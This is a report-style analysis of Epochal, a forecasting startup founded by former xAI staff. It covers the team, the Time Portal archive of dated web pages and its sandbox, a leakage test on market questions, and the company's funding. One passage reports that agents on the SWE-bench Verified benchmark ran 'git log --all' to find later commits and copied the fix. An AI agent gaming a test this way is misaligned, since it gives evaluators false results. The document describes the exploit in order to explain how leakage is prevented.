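Cedar News wrote in November 2026 that Zhang had set up Epochal with Dai and Kroiss "earlier this year", but didn't name a month. All three left xAI around March, so they probably founded the company in the spring or summer.

量子位 and 东方财富网 both report that the team built Time Portal in 90 days. If those 90 days ended at the launch on 24 November, work began around 26 August, five months after the first reports that Kroiss was leaving xAI. Work may have started somewhat earlier, because Epochal also tested the product before releasing it. None of the launch reports covers the months between the news about Kroiss and the start of work, when the founders may have been hiring or working on something they later dropped.

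The table lists the basic facts about the company and what the launch reports give for each.

| Fact | What the launch reports give |
|---|---|
| Founding date | 2026, no month |
| Location | Not reported |
| Number of staff | Not reported; five people named |
| Zhang's role | Chief executive |
| Dai's and Kroiss's roles | Co-founders, no other titles or duties reported |

A reporter for 量子位 tried the free version of Time Portal and found it was available only in the United States. This is weak evidence that the company is based there, since a foreign company might also start with American customers.

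Eclibra's *Epochal* (2026) counts five people in the core team. Eclibra labels the author an AI agent, so the count is weak evidence, but it matches the three founders and two senior hires 量子位 named. The full staff is probably larger, because the company also has people from other AI laboratories.

How impressive the 90-day figure is depends on the number of staff. Five people working every day for 90 days would put in 450 person-days of work, while 30 people would put in 2,700. Time Portal would be an impressive achievement for 30 people and a far more impressive one for five.

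The founders' backgrounds suggest that Kroiss would run the computing systems, Dai would design the models, and Zhang would work on training and manage the company. But this is a guess, and Zhang has worked outside his specialty before, when Musk moved him to image and video generation at xAI.

### Zhang's plan for a small team

In his launch statement, Zhang described the team as engineers, researchers and product developers who believe in vertical integration and think a small team with a single purpose can change the world, according to 量子位. Vertical integration here means that Epochal itself makes the data, the search engine, the environment in which agents run and, eventually, the forecasting model, instead of buying them from others.

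This approach makes technical sense because filtering pages by date doesn't remove every hint about the future. Suppose Epochal bought its search results from an ordinary search engine and removed every page published after the chosen date. If that date were in 1998, an agent searching for promising internet companies would see only old pages, but the search engine might still rank them by how popular they are today. Pages about Google, founded that year, could come first because of Google's later success. To remove this hint, a developer has to rank pages using only information available at the time, which is hard to do without controlling the search engine.

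The founders had also seen a small group work quickly at xAI, where Grok-1 took only a few months.

But a small team has to keep all these parts working at once. An engineer who is repairing the crawler, which collects web pages, isn't improving the model. Epochal will also compete with companies that have far more people doing each job. 量子位 reports that Zhang called Time Portal a warm-up project. The frontier model Epochal plans next will probably need much more computing power and a different mix of work.

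The "every layer" claim also has limits. Time Portal's environment for agents runs on Ubuntu, a free operating system, and supplies software packages that other people wrote. It isn't clear from the launch reports whether Epochal owns or rents its computers.

### Alex Bocharoff

Alex Bocharoff is a senior machine learning engineer who previously worked at Cloudflare and xAI, according to 量子位. Faisal writes that Bocharoff and Frank Luan, the other named hire, have leadership roles at Epochal, but doesn't give their titles. Neither report gives the dates of their earlier jobs or mentions any publications.

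Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors. It delivers pages quickly, blocks attacks and helps website owners recognise automated visitors, including AI companies' crawlers. An engineer who worked on recognising crawlers may know what makes a site block one, such as too many requests in a short time. But Cloudflare has many other products, and 量子位 doesn't say which ones Bocharoff worked on.

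Epochal could use such knowledge. 量子位 reports that the company's crawler can collect more than 10 billion pages a day. Epochal tracks more than 7 trillion web addresses, so visiting each of them once at that rate would take about 700 days. A news site's front page may change every few minutes, while an old personal page may never change again. The crawler therefore has to predict which pages are worth another visit, and machine learning is well suited to that.

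### Frank Luan

Frank Luan led the data scaling team at xAI, according to 量子位, which doesn't describe the team's work. At a company that trains language models, scaling data usually means collecting more text and preparing it for training. Engineers remove menus and advertisements from web pages, discard spam and delete duplicates.

Each of these steps is simple for one page but hard for a trillion. If a program needs a thousandth of a second per page, one processor core would take about 32 years to process a trillion pages, and 10,000 cores would take about 28 hours. A program that crashes on one page in a million would crash a million times. Speed matters all the more because engineers have to repeat much of the work whenever they improve a filter. 量子位 reports that Epochal's team made its code for comparing pages about ten times faster per core by rewriting it in the programming language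 Rust. A similar speedup would cut the 28 hours to less than three.

Luan's experience at xAI therefore seems directly useful, though an archive for forecasting must also keep earlier versions of pages and record accurately when each appeared. Suppose a news site publishes an unemployment figure at 9:00 and corrects it at 11:00. The corrected article is usually enough for ordinary pretraining, but an agent forecasting as of 10:00 needs the original. If the correction were mistakenly dated before 10:00, the agent would receive information from the future.

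Ying Sheng, who also left xAI and now runs the AI company RadixArk, made a similar point when congratulating the team. According to 量子位, Sheng wrote that the first step toward predicting the future is to get timestamped data that is accurate enough.

### People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Epochal's team said that former employees of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had joined the founders, according to Коммерсантъ's *Выходцы из xAI Илона Маска запустили ИИ-стартап для предсказания будущего* (2026). 东方财富网 also calls them former employees, while Cedar News and Faisal call them former researchers. "Employees" could also include recruiters, lawyers and salespeople.

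None of these four reports names the people or says how many there are. There could be as few as three, one from each laboratory, or fewer if someone had worked at two of them. Kroiss worked at DeepMind, but Коммерсантъ describes people who joined the founders, so at least one other person probably came from there. Neither Bocharoff nor Luan is reported to have worked at any of the three laboratories.

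The list is some evidence that Epochal can recruit. People with experience at these companies usually have other well-paid options, and these hires joined before Epochal had released anything. But they may have left those companies long before joining Epochal, and the reports don't include what Epochal pays them.

It is hard to judge what these hires can do from the list without names, dates and projects. Someone who helped train a frontier model at OpenAI in 2026 would bring recent knowledge that is very hard to find elsewhere. Someone who left in 2020 would have missed most of the changes since then, and someone who worked on the design of a chatbot's menus would bring a different skill. Former employees usually have to keep their old company's secrets, so Epochal gains their general experience but not the right to use that company's code or unpublished methods.

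All five people named so far worked at xAI. They probably needed little time to learn to work together, which helps explain how they built Time Portal so quickly. But people trained in the same place risk sharing habits and blind spots. People from other laboratories could correct for that if they have enough influence, but neither of the two named senior hires is known to have come from one.

### Which skills the team is known to have

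The next table compares Epochal's main tasks with the reported experience of the five named people.

| Task | Named people with relevant experience |
|---|---|
| Collecting web pages | Possibly Bocharoff, from Cloudflare |
| Cleaning and storing data | Luan, from xAI; Kroiss, from DeepMind |
| Searching the archive | None reported |
| Running many agents at once | Kroiss, from DeepMind |
| Designing and training a model | Zhang, Dai and Kroiss |
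| Writing questions and judging forecasts | None reported |
| Obtaining rights to use web pages | None reported |

Kroiss has worked with data on roughly the scale Epochal needs. If an average page takes up 100 kilobytes, collecting 10 billion pages a day means receiving about 11.6 gigabytes per second. Reverb, the storage system Kroiss helped build at DeepMind, handled about 11 gigabytes per second on a single server in tests. But Reverb held recent experience for training, while Epochal has to keep its pages permanently and find any of them by date.

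Epochal's team probably has search expertise that has not become public. According to 量子位, Epochal wanted searches of the distant past to be as fast as searches of the present, and a new index made searches of the distant past about twice as fast as its earlier design did. Someone on the team evidently knows how to build a search engine or learned quickly.

A more important gap is experience in judging forecasts. Zhang's early research on uncertainty is relevant, and the founders can calculate a squared error, but interpreting the errors is harder. An agent that copies the price on a prediction market will usually score well without adding any information, so a useful test compares the agent's forecast with the market price at the same moment.

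Even then, a real improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose an agent's squared error is on average 0.01 lower than the market's, and the difference between the two varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. With *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is

0.15 ÷ √*n*.

With 100 questions this is 0.015, which is larger than the improvement. Reducing it to 0.005, half the improvement, takes about 900 questions, or more if many of them are related.

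People who have run forecasting tournaments also know how to write a question that two readers will understand the same way, and what to do when the outcome is disputed. For its first test, Epochal avoided much of this work by using existing questions from Kalshi and Polymarket. But both exchanges opened in the 2020s, so to train agents on the late 1990s, Epochal will have to find other sources of questions or write its own. A language model could draft them, but someone still has to check that the rules are clear and that the wording doesn't give away the answer. For example, a question dated 1998 about whether Google will become the most popular search engine suggests that Google is worth asking about.

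Epochal may also need people who can negotiate with publishers and archives. A crawler started in 2026 can't collect a page that disappeared in 1998, so a copy has to come from someone who saved it. According to Constantin, the company has not said how it gathered its pages or whether it has licences for them.

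## What the team built first: a searchable archive of the past web

Time Portal is the first evidence of what this team can build, though it shows more about their ability to build search and computing systems than about their ability to forecast. Epochal is testing whether models trained with Time Portal forecast better but has published no results, according to *xAI华人联创创业* (李楠, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人.

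### Keeping later information out

Time Portal has three parts. Search finds pages that were online at a chosen moment. For example, if a developer sets the date to midnight on 1 March 2025 and searches for the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision, Search returns only pages that were online then. Fetch returns the contents of a page as it stood at the chosen moment. Sandbox is a virtual computer on which an agent can run programs.

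Unlike Time Portal, the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, returns the copy closest to the requested time, even if that copy is slightly later. 量子位 describes a case in which the closest copy came 72 seconds after the requested time, so Time Portal used an older one instead. When Time Portal has no older copy, it reports that it can't find the page.

Suppose a central bank announces a decision at 14:00, and an agent has to forecast it as of 13:59:30. The archive has two copies of the bank's front page, from 11:30 and 14:00:42. The second is only 72 seconds too late, but it reveals the decision. The first is safe but two and a half hours old, so the agent may miss a speech that the bank posted at 13:00. The rule therefore prevents leakage but leaves out some information that was available at the time. The loss is tiny for a news site with a copy every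 minute, but could be months of changes for a page from 1998 with two copies a year.

An agent that can run programs may also find the answer without searching the web. 李楠 gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test. It gave agents the code as it was before the fix, but the project's stored history still included later changes. In September 2025 it emerged that some agents had run "git log --all", which lists those changes, and copied the solution.

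Epochal's sandbox blocks such shortcuts in four ways. Its clock shows the chosen time, and it runs a version of the Ubuntu operating system from that period. The installers pip, npm and apt offer only software that was available by then. Any program that tries to reach the web, including one the agent wrote, has to go through Time Portal.

高允毅 (2026) overstates the case in 雷峰网's *xAI 三杰造了台「互联网时光机」* by writing that an agent inside the sandbox can't tell it from the real past. Ubuntu first came out in 2004, and pip and npm are newer still, so a sandbox set to 1998 can't run a version of any of them from that year. A model trained on text about the iPhone and the pandemic also has evidence that a clock showing 1998 is wrong.

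### Finding the right version of a page

Time Portal uses a single index for all dates, because a separate index for each year would mean storing ten copies of a page that stayed unchanged for ten years. Epochal also wanted the same search to return its results in the same order every time. Otherwise, during training, one attempt could score better than another just because the search engine happened to put a useful page first.

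Most pages in the index have only one version, but about 1% have five or more. Databases that keep old versions usually record when each version started and stopped being current. Suppose a page appears at 9:00, changes at 11:00 and 14:00, and disappears at 16:00. When the 14:00 version arrives, the database has to add an end time to the 11:00 version. For pages that change every minute, this rewriting takes a lot of computing power.

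Epochal stores only each version's start time. For a request for the page as of 12:30, the system looks for the latest version that started by then, the one from 11:00. When the page disappears, the system adds a marker called a tombstone, so a request for 17:00 returns nothing. According to 高允毅, this design halved the code for tracking versions.

Older periods are harder to search because the archive has so few pages from them. If the words "interest rate" appear on 50 million pages, but only two million pages in the archive are from before 1999, it is faster to search those two million for the words than to find all 50 million and check their dates. For a search of 2026, the opposite order is better. Time Portal chooses the order based on how many pages the period has.

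Time Portal makes a similar choice when it searches by meaning instead of exact words. To save time, such searches normally check only the most promising parts of an index, but this can miss relevant pages when few are old enough to qualify. In those cases, Time Portal checks every page.

### Removing duplicates

News agencies' articles appear on hundreds of sites, often with different headlines, and the copies would fill the index and crowd out other search results. Comparing every pair of pages is impractical, since a trillion pages form about 5 × 10²³ pairs. Epochal instead uses MinHash, an established method that compares a short fingerprint of each page.

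MinHash first divides each page into overlapping runs of, for example, five words. If two copies of a press release have 500 runs each and share 450, they have 550 distinct runs between them, so their similarity is 450/550, or 82%. A formula called a hash function then turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. MinHash keeps only the smallest number for each page.

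Each of the 550 runs is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two pages' smallest numbers match exactly when that run is on both pages, so the chance of a match is 82%, the same as the similarity. With 128 hash functions, about 105 of the smallest numbers should match, which gives a good estimate of the similarity without comparing the texts.

A developer can avoid comparing every pair of fingerprints by dividing each one into 16 groups of eight numbers and comparing only pages that have at least one identical group. Two pages that are 82% similar have about a 97% chance of sharing a group, while two that are 30% similar have about a 0.1% chance. These settings are an example, and Epochal may use others.

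Epochal removed nearly half of the content as duplicates, 高允毅 reports. But similar pages can differ in an important detail. A 500-word article has 496 runs of five consecutive words, and changing "raised" to "cut" in one sentence alters only five, so the two versions are still 98% similar. Epochal found this problem with company reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which use nearly the same wording with different figures. It now tells them apart by their filing numbers. The launch coverage doesn't explain how the system treats a news article in which one important word has changed.

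Some pages change constantly without adding anything new. One produced almost 10,000 false versions in a day because its images rotated. Epochal keeps at most one version of such a page per minute, or 1,440 a day. But other pages do change often. The crawler visited one address 2,082 times in a day and found 690 real changes, according to 李楠.

### The size of the archive and where it came from

Epochal says its archive holds more than a trillion pages from 30 years. Common Crawl, a public collection that many AI developers use, has 339 billion saved copies of pages from 18 years, according to Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026). Those copies take up more than 10 petabytes, or about 30 kilobytes each. At that size, a trillion pages would take up about 30 petabytes, so Epochal's archive seems to be about three times as large as Common Crawl, though the two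 may count pages differently.

The total number of pages doesn't show how well the archive covers the past. At 10 billion pages a day, at least ten times the Wayback Machine's average, Epochal's crawler would collect 900 billion pages in 90 days, all as they looked in 2026. So the archive could hold a trillion pages and still have very few from 1998. A page count for each year would be more useful to a developer who wants to train a model on old events.

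Constantin noted that Epochal has not disclosed its sources or any licences, so the origin of the older pages is unclear. Common Crawl could have supplied many of them, but its 18 years of crawls go back only to about 2008. The Wayback Machine is an obvious possible source because it has saved pages since 1996, the year Epochal's archive starts according to 量子位, but the matching dates don't prove that Epochal used it. In its own demonstration, Epochal sends an agent back to 1995, so at least some pages must have come from another source or have dates that don't depend on when someone saved them.

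How far a developer can trust the archive's dates depends on where they come from. If the archive uses the date given on the page, a page dated 1997 may include edits made in 2003. If it uses the date of the first saved copy, a page from 1997 that nobody saved until 1999 will be missing from a search of 1998.

Licensing matters because publishers usually own the copyright in their articles, and a public archive's copy doesn't give others permission to sell access to them. 李楠 reports that Epochal's contracts for large customers include permission to train models. Without knowing what rights Epochal has, a customer can't tell whether that permission covers the publishers' text or only the use of Epochal's service. A successful claim by a large publisher could also force Epochal to remove pages, and an agent that repeated an old test would then have fewer pages to read.

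### The test on 347 market questions

To test how closely Time Portal reproduces the past, Epochal first had agents forecast 347 open questions from Kalshi and Polymarket using the live web. A few weeks later, when the outcomes were known, agents answered the same questions again. One group used Time Portal set to the time of the original forecast, another used the current web, and a third had no web access. Epochal then compared each group's errors on each question with those from the live run.

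The correlation is 1 if the errors in the two runs rise and fall together perfectly from question to question, and 0 if they have no such relationship. Its square is the share of the variation that the two runs have in common.

| Second run | Correlation with the live run | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Time Portal | 0.98 | 96% |
| No web access | 0.49 | 24% |
| Current web | 0.16 | 3% |

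Agents with the current web could look up the outcomes, so their errors almost disappeared and had little relation to the original live errors. Agents without the web made larger errors, but these still somewhat resembled the live ones, probably because surprising results are hard to predict with or without a search engine. Agents with Time Portal did well and badly on nearly the same questions as they had live, which is strong evidence that they had much the same information.

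The correlation doesn't measure how well the agents forecast. An agent could have squared errors of 0.36, 0.64 and 0.81 on three questions, and the same errors in the replay. The correlation would be 1, but every error would be larger than the 0.25 the agent would get by always answering 50%.

Correlation can also miss some kinds of leakage. If later information cut those three errors in half, to 0.18, 0.32 and 0.405, the correlation would still be 1. Comparing the average errors of the two runs would reveal the difference. The reports don't give those averages, although a shift that large should be visible in the scatter plot that Epochal published. A second live run at the same time as the first would have helped too, because agents can give different answers to the same question even with identical information. If the two live runs had a correlation of about 0.98, the replay would match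 a live run about as closely as another live run does.

The test's more serious limit is that all its questions were recent. Epochal's crawler could save important pages every minute while the agents made their live forecasts, but nobody saved pages that often in 1998. Epochal can't repeat the test for 1998, because the same agents would have had to make forecasts at the time.

### What the model already knows

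The test also avoided leakage from pretraining, because its agents made their first forecasts before the outcomes existed. An agent that goes back to early 2008 may have been trained on thousands of articles about the financial crisis later that year. 高允毅 gives this example and says Time Portal has not fully solved the problem.

Suppose an agent would have an average squared error of 0.20 if it didn't know any of the outcomes. If it remembers 30% of them and answers those questions with near certainty, its average falls to 0.14. On questions about the real future, the error will be 0.20 again. It could be higher, because training has rewarded the agent for being confident whenever an event seems familiar.

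The safest remedy is to use only events from after the model's training text ends, but this leaves little to train on. If that text runs to June 2026 and the developer starts in December, only six months of a 30-year archive are usable. Many questions from those months will concern the same elections and share prices.

Epochal could use much more of the archive by pretraining its own model in date order. The model would read text up to the end of 2005, practise forecasting the events of 2006, then read the text from 2006 and move on to 2007, so it would attempt each question before reading the answer. But the early versions would have much less text to learn from than today's models, and a single misdated article could reveal an outcome. The launch coverage doesn't mention such a plan.

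An easier option is to ask the model each question without web access and remove the ones it seems to remember, but this can bias the training data. For example, out of 100 events that each have a 95% chance of happening, 95 might happen. If the developer removes every question the model answered confidently and correctly, only the five events that didn't happen are left, and a model trained on them will learn that likely events don't happen. Removing every question the model answered confidently, right or wrong, avoids this bias but also loses many easy questions whose answers it didn't remember.

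Developers can also choose events that few people wrote about, such as a small region's unemployment rate in a given month. A model is less likely to have memorized these figures, and statistical agencies have published thousands of them. But a model that practises mostly on regional statistics may not get much better at forecasting wars or elections.

### Other ways to replay the past

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, used this kind of replay before Epochal. In 2025 it published *Bench to the Future*, a test with hundreds of questions whose outcomes are already known. Each question comes with a fixed collection of tens of thousands of web pages from before the outcome. FutureSearch found that agents using these collections produced results comparable to those of agents using the live web. It planned to apply the first remedy for memory by continuing to add questions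 as newer models learned about later events.

A fixed collection is easy to check and gives every agent the same pages. But an agent that thinks of an unusual line of research may find nothing on it because nobody collected the relevant pages. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) makes this criticism and instead proposes a system that approximately reconstructs the web at a past date by filtering out later content. Filtering doesn't need an archive of a trillion pages, but it can't bring back a page that has disappeared, and it has to detect later additions to old articles.

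Keenable sells web search to AI developers, and its Time Machine product searches old copies of pages. Keenable's main index covers more than 100 billion documents, about a tenth of the number Epochal gives for its archive. But Keenable offers 100,000 free requests a month, while 李楠 reports that a new Epochal account gets 100 searches and page requests in total, plus an hour in the sandbox. An agent that needs 20 requests per question would use up Epochal's allowance after five questions.

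| System | Source of past pages | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *Bench to the Future* | A fixed collection for each question | An agent can't look beyond it |
| *Agentic Time Machine* | Web content with later material filtered out | Deleted pages and unnoticed edits |
| Time Portal | A general archive with dated versions | Few copies of older pages |

Time Portal combines a very large archive with a sandbox from the same date, which makes it the most complete of these systems for agents that write and run programs. No one yet knows how much this helps agents forecast, since many questions need only searching and reading.

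### How good AI forecasters already are

Epochal is aiming for superhuman forecasting, and AI systems have almost caught up with the best human forecasters. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. No AI had won it before. 高允毅 writes that a system from the company Mantic beat every human competitor in an international contest in 2026, probably the same one.

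Teams of professionals are a harder test than individual contestants. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asked between May and August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

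AI forecasters are not clearly superhuman yet, but they improved a lot in a year without Time Portal. Much of the improvement probably came from better general models, which every company with a forecasting agent can use. By the time Epochal has its own model, matching professional forecasters may no longer be impressive. Epochal will have to beat agents that use the best models from much larger companies.

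Forecasts on some questions may have little room to improve. For events with a 70% chance, even a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.21, and one who says 60% does only 0.01 worse. Forecasts could improve more on questions about the distant future or subjects that few people study, where today's forecasts may be much further from the real chances.

Epochal is also selling Time Portal to other AI labs. If training on replayed history works as well as the founders hope, some of Epochal's competitors will be able to use the same archive.

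## Guodong Zhang's $100 million investment

Training a frontier model will probably cost Epochal much more than building the archive did, and Zhang's investment is the company's only reported funding. Articles based on Bloomberg's report of 24 November 2026 agree that the sum is $100 million but differ on whether Zhang has already paid it.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it says about the money |
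|---|---|---|
| Constantin | 24 November | Zhang has put it in |
| InternetUA | 25 November | Zhang is investing it |
| 东方财富网 | 25 November | Zhang will invest it |
| Cedar News | 25 November | Zhang provided it |
| Faisal | 25 November | Zhang wrote a "personal check" |
| Коммерсантъ | 26 November | Zhang put it in |
| Eclibra | 4 December | All three founders put it in (headline); Zhang did (summary) |

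Translation could explain much of this. If Bloomberg wrote that Zhang "is investing" the money, as InternetUA's present tense suggests, the English phrase could mean that he has paid it, has started to pay it or plans to, and a translator may have to choose one of these meanings. The articles also differ on the number of sources, with InternetUA and 东方财富网 referring to several people familiar with the matter and Коммерсантъ to one.

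Cedar News's headline went further, announcing that Epochal "launches with $100M", and Faisal used nearly the same words. In startup news, this usually means that outside investors have examined a company and bought part of it, which nobody has reported about Epochal. Eclibra's headline credits Dai and Kroiss for the money, which is wrong if Bloomberg's report that it came from Zhang is right.

Private companies often decline to discuss their funding, so Epochal's refusal to comment is not evidence for or against the figure. The unnamed sources may have had a reason to mention a large sum, since it helps a new company recruit. Zhang is probably Epochal's main funder, but it is less certain that he has paid the full $100 million.

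### What Epochal has not disclosed

Epochal has not said how much Zhang has paid so far, whether he bought shares or made a loan, what the company is worth, or how much of it each founder owns.

If Zhang has only promised the money, he could stop paying when early results disappoint him or his other investments lose value. Money already in Epochal's account belongs to the company, so its managers can safely sign a two-year contract for computers.

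The form of the investment determines who gains if Epochal does well. Suppose the three founders each owned a third of the company before the investment and nobody else holds shares. If Epochal was worth *V* million dollars at that point and Zhang bought $100 million of new shares, those shares make up

100 ÷ (*V* + 100)

of the company. The table shows what the founders would receive if another company later bought Epochal for $150 million. It ignores interest and tax.

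| Form of the investment | Zhang's stake | Dai's and Kroiss's stakes | Zhang receives | Dai and Kroiss each receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 33.3% | 33.3% each | $116.7 million | $16.7 million |
| Shares, *V* = 100 | 66.7% | 16.7% each | $100 million | $25 million |
| Shares, *V* = 300 | 50% | 25% each | $75 million | $37.5 million |

With a loan, Dai and Kroiss keep the largest stakes but receive the least from this sale, because a company must repay its debts before paying shareholders. If the price were $1 billion, the loan would be best for them: they would receive $300 million each, compared with $167 million or $250 million if Zhang had bought shares.

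Many investors choose something in between, such as preferred shares, which let them either take their money back first or share in the gains. An outside investor would also have bargained over *V*. Without one, the founders had to agree on any price among themselves.

### Where the money could have come from

No published source explains how Zhang came to have $100 million. The obvious guess is that it came from his xAI shares, since a co-founder could have turned such shares into cash under the terms of the SpaceX merger.

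Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares. Current and former xAI staff, except Musk, had until 27 February 2026 to choose $75.46 in cash instead for each unrestricted share of the main types. *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says* (Wang, 2026) had reported that the cash option was for some executives, but the agreement also covers ordinary employees, contractors and directors. The Decoder, citing an email obtained by the Wall Street Journal, likewise wrote that employees could sell their shares back.

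Bloomberg reported that Zhang announced his exit from xAI on 12 March, so he was probably still there when the deadline passed. Leaving earlier would not have excluded him.

Raising $100 million would require selling about 1.33 million xAI shares at $75.46 each before tax, or about 2.1 million if the tax rate were 37%. xAI had 3.19 billion shares outstanding at the end of January, so 2.1 million is less than 0.07% of the company. A co-founder could easily have owned that much, but the agreement doesn't include Zhang's name or holding.

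Some of Zhang's shares may not have qualified for the cash option, which excluded restricted shares. Restricted shares depend on the holder's performance or continued work for the company. SpaceX listed 44.73 million restricted xAI shares, worth about $3.4 billion at the cash price, but did not name their owners. If any were Zhang's, he may have lost them by leaving in March.

Zhang could also have kept his SpaceX stock and sold it after the company went public. SpaceX split each share into five in May, so one old xAI share corresponded to 0.7165 new SpaceX shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected offering price of $135 per share. At that price, an old xAI share was worth about $97, or 28% more than the cash option.

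But insiders had to wait to sell their stock. According to Fortune (2026), most of them could sell 7% of it on each of several dates in August, September and October, and more after SpaceX's quarterly results. The largest release, 1.3 billion shares, was due after the results in the fall, according to The New York Times' *SpaceX’s bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier*. To raise $100 million by selling 7% on a single date, an insider would have needed about $1.4 billion of stock.

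*A billion SpaceX shares unlock Thursday. Wall Street isn't worried* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first release, on 6 August, covered nearly a billion shares worth around $100 billion. That puts the price at roughly $100 per share, which makes an old xAI share worth about $72. An employee who waited until then to sell would have received slightly less than one who took the cash in February.

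Once the restrictions ended, shareholders could also borrow against their stock without asking the company, according to Fortune (2026). Such a loan lets them raise cash without selling shares. But if the share price falls far enough, the lender can demand more security or sell the shares, and a founder who had promised the cash to a startup would still have to keep that commitment.

The timing fits more than one of these routes. Cash from the merger would have arrived around the time Zhang left xAI, and the 90 days of work on Time Portal began about three weeks after the first release of SpaceX shares. Zhang may also have had other investments, family money or an ordinary loan. No source connects any of these to Epochal, so the origin of the money is unknown.

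### What $100 million buys

Renting a thousand AI chips for a year would cost $26.3 million, assuming they run all year (8.76 million chip-hours) at $3 per chip-hour. Actual rents depend on the type of chip and the length of the contract. The total would be $17.5 million at $2 per chip-hour and $43.8 million at $5.

Storing the archive is cheaper. If a cloud company charged two cents per gigabyte per month, storing about 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) would cost $7.2 million a year. Epochal could save money by buying disks. At $20 per terabyte, disks for three copies would cost $1.8 million once, plus machines and electricity. The archive also keeps growing. If a tenth of the 10 billion pages the crawler can collect each day were new or changed, they would add about 11 petabytes a year.

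If 30 employees cost $500,000 each, including benefits, staff would cost $15 million a year. Ordinary computers for crawling and searching might cost another $5 million. With cloud storage, the total excluding AI chips would be $27.2 million a year. The table shows how long $100 million would last with different numbers of chips.

| AI chips rented all year | Cost of chips per year | Total cost per year | Time until the money runs out |
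|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $6.6 million | $33.8 million | 36 months |
| 1,000 | $26.3 million | $53.5 million | 22 months |
| 5,000 | $131.4 million | $158.6 million | 8 months |
| 10,000 | $262.8 million | $290.0 million | 4 months |

These figures leave out income from customers, legal costs and payments to publishers, and any of them could be large. Even so, the money seems ample for running Time Portal and doing research for two or three years.

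A frontier model is another matter. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token the model reads. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and reads 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% of that in practice, would need 8.3 million hours. That is almost a year for a thousand chips and would cost $25 million. Epochal could afford one such run, perhaps two. But GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained at about this scale according to outside estimates, and the largest training runs of 2025 used more than ten times as much computation.

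The founders are used to having much more than $100 million to work with. At $3 per chip-hour, renting as many chips as xAI had in its Colossus supercomputer would cost $100 million a week.

Reinforcement learning on past questions could be much cheaper than pretraining. An agent that takes 20 steps, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each, costs $0.23 per forecast at 2025 prices for xAI's small coding model. Sixteen attempts at each of 100,000 questions would cost $368,000, or about $11 million with a model 30 times as expensive. The training updates would add to this, but the total could still fit Epochal's budget.

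The cheapest plan is to train an openly released model to forecast. But such a model has already been trained on text about many past events, so Epochal would have to pay to pretrain its own model to make full use of the archive's older pages. Its budget therefore limits how much of the archive it can fully use.

### What similar companies have raised

Two companies with founders who left xAI have reportedly raised more than the $100 million Zhang invested. River AI, Igor Babuschkin's company, works on personalized AI and raised $1.1 billion in August 2026, according to Constantin. Yuchen He and Eric Zelikman helped found the research lab Humans&. Press reports in January 2026 put its first funding round at $480 million and its valuation at $4.48 billion.

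Sooth Labs's aims are closer to Epochal's. Former Meta employees founded it to build models that help businesses forecast geopolitical and market events. In April 2026 it was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). The venture capital firm Felicis Ventures was set to lead the round. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, were also backing the company.

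The last column of the table converts each sum into chips, as if the company spent everything on rent at $3 per chip-hour.

| Company | Money | Chips it could rent for a year |
|---|---|---|
| River AI | $1.1 billion | 41,900 |
| Humans& | $480 million | 18,300 |
| Epochal | $100 million, reported | 3,800 |
| Sooth Labs | About $50 million, sought in April | 1,900 |

Epochal is well funded for a forecasting startup, but it has little money for a company that wants to build a frontier model. Sooth Labs would have half as much, but its backers could also introduce it to customers and recruits, whom Zhang and his co-founders have to find themselves.

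### The case for self-funding

Founders who fund their own company keep more of it. Sooth Labs' valuation included the new money, so its investors would get about 15% of the company for $50 million. If Epochal had raised $100 million from outside investors at the same valuation, those investors would own about 30% and would probably have asked for a board seat.

Control may matter to Zhang because Musk reportedly relieved him of his main duties at xAI. If Zhang owns most of Epochal's voting shares, nobody there could easily do the same to him. He has not publicly given this as a reason, though, and Dai and Kroiss may have no more protection than they had at xAI.

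Self-funding also saves time, because raising money from investors can take months. Epochal's founders could start hiring as soon as Zhang paid. Self-funding may have saved them less time than usual, because investors in 2026 were eager to back people from leading AI labs.

The lack of outside deadlines suits forecasting particularly well. Venture capital funds usually have to return money to their own investors within about ten years, so they want regular signs of growth. A company under that pressure might favour questions that resolve next week, because it could show good results sooner. Zhang can wait for questions that take two years, but his $100 million would last only 22 months with a thousand chips.

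Musk's early funding of SpaceX is the best-known example of this kind of patience. He had put about $100 million into the company by March 2006, when its first rocket failed. The next two also failed, and the fourth reached orbit in September 2008. An investor who answered to others might have given up sooner. But Musk's money alone was not enough. NASA began paying for part of SpaceX's development in 2006, and the venture capital firm Founders Fund invested $20 million in 2008. The example is also subject to survivorship bias, because founders who were just as patient but lost everything don't become famous for it.

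DeepSeek is a closer match. Liang Wenfeng started the Chinese AI company in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded, and didn't need venture capital to build its first models. DeepSeek put the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per hour. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and salaries. A founder's money can therefore produce a very good model, but High-Flyer was a business with income and already owned thousands of AI chips. Nobody has reported that Zhang has a similar source of income or supply of chips.

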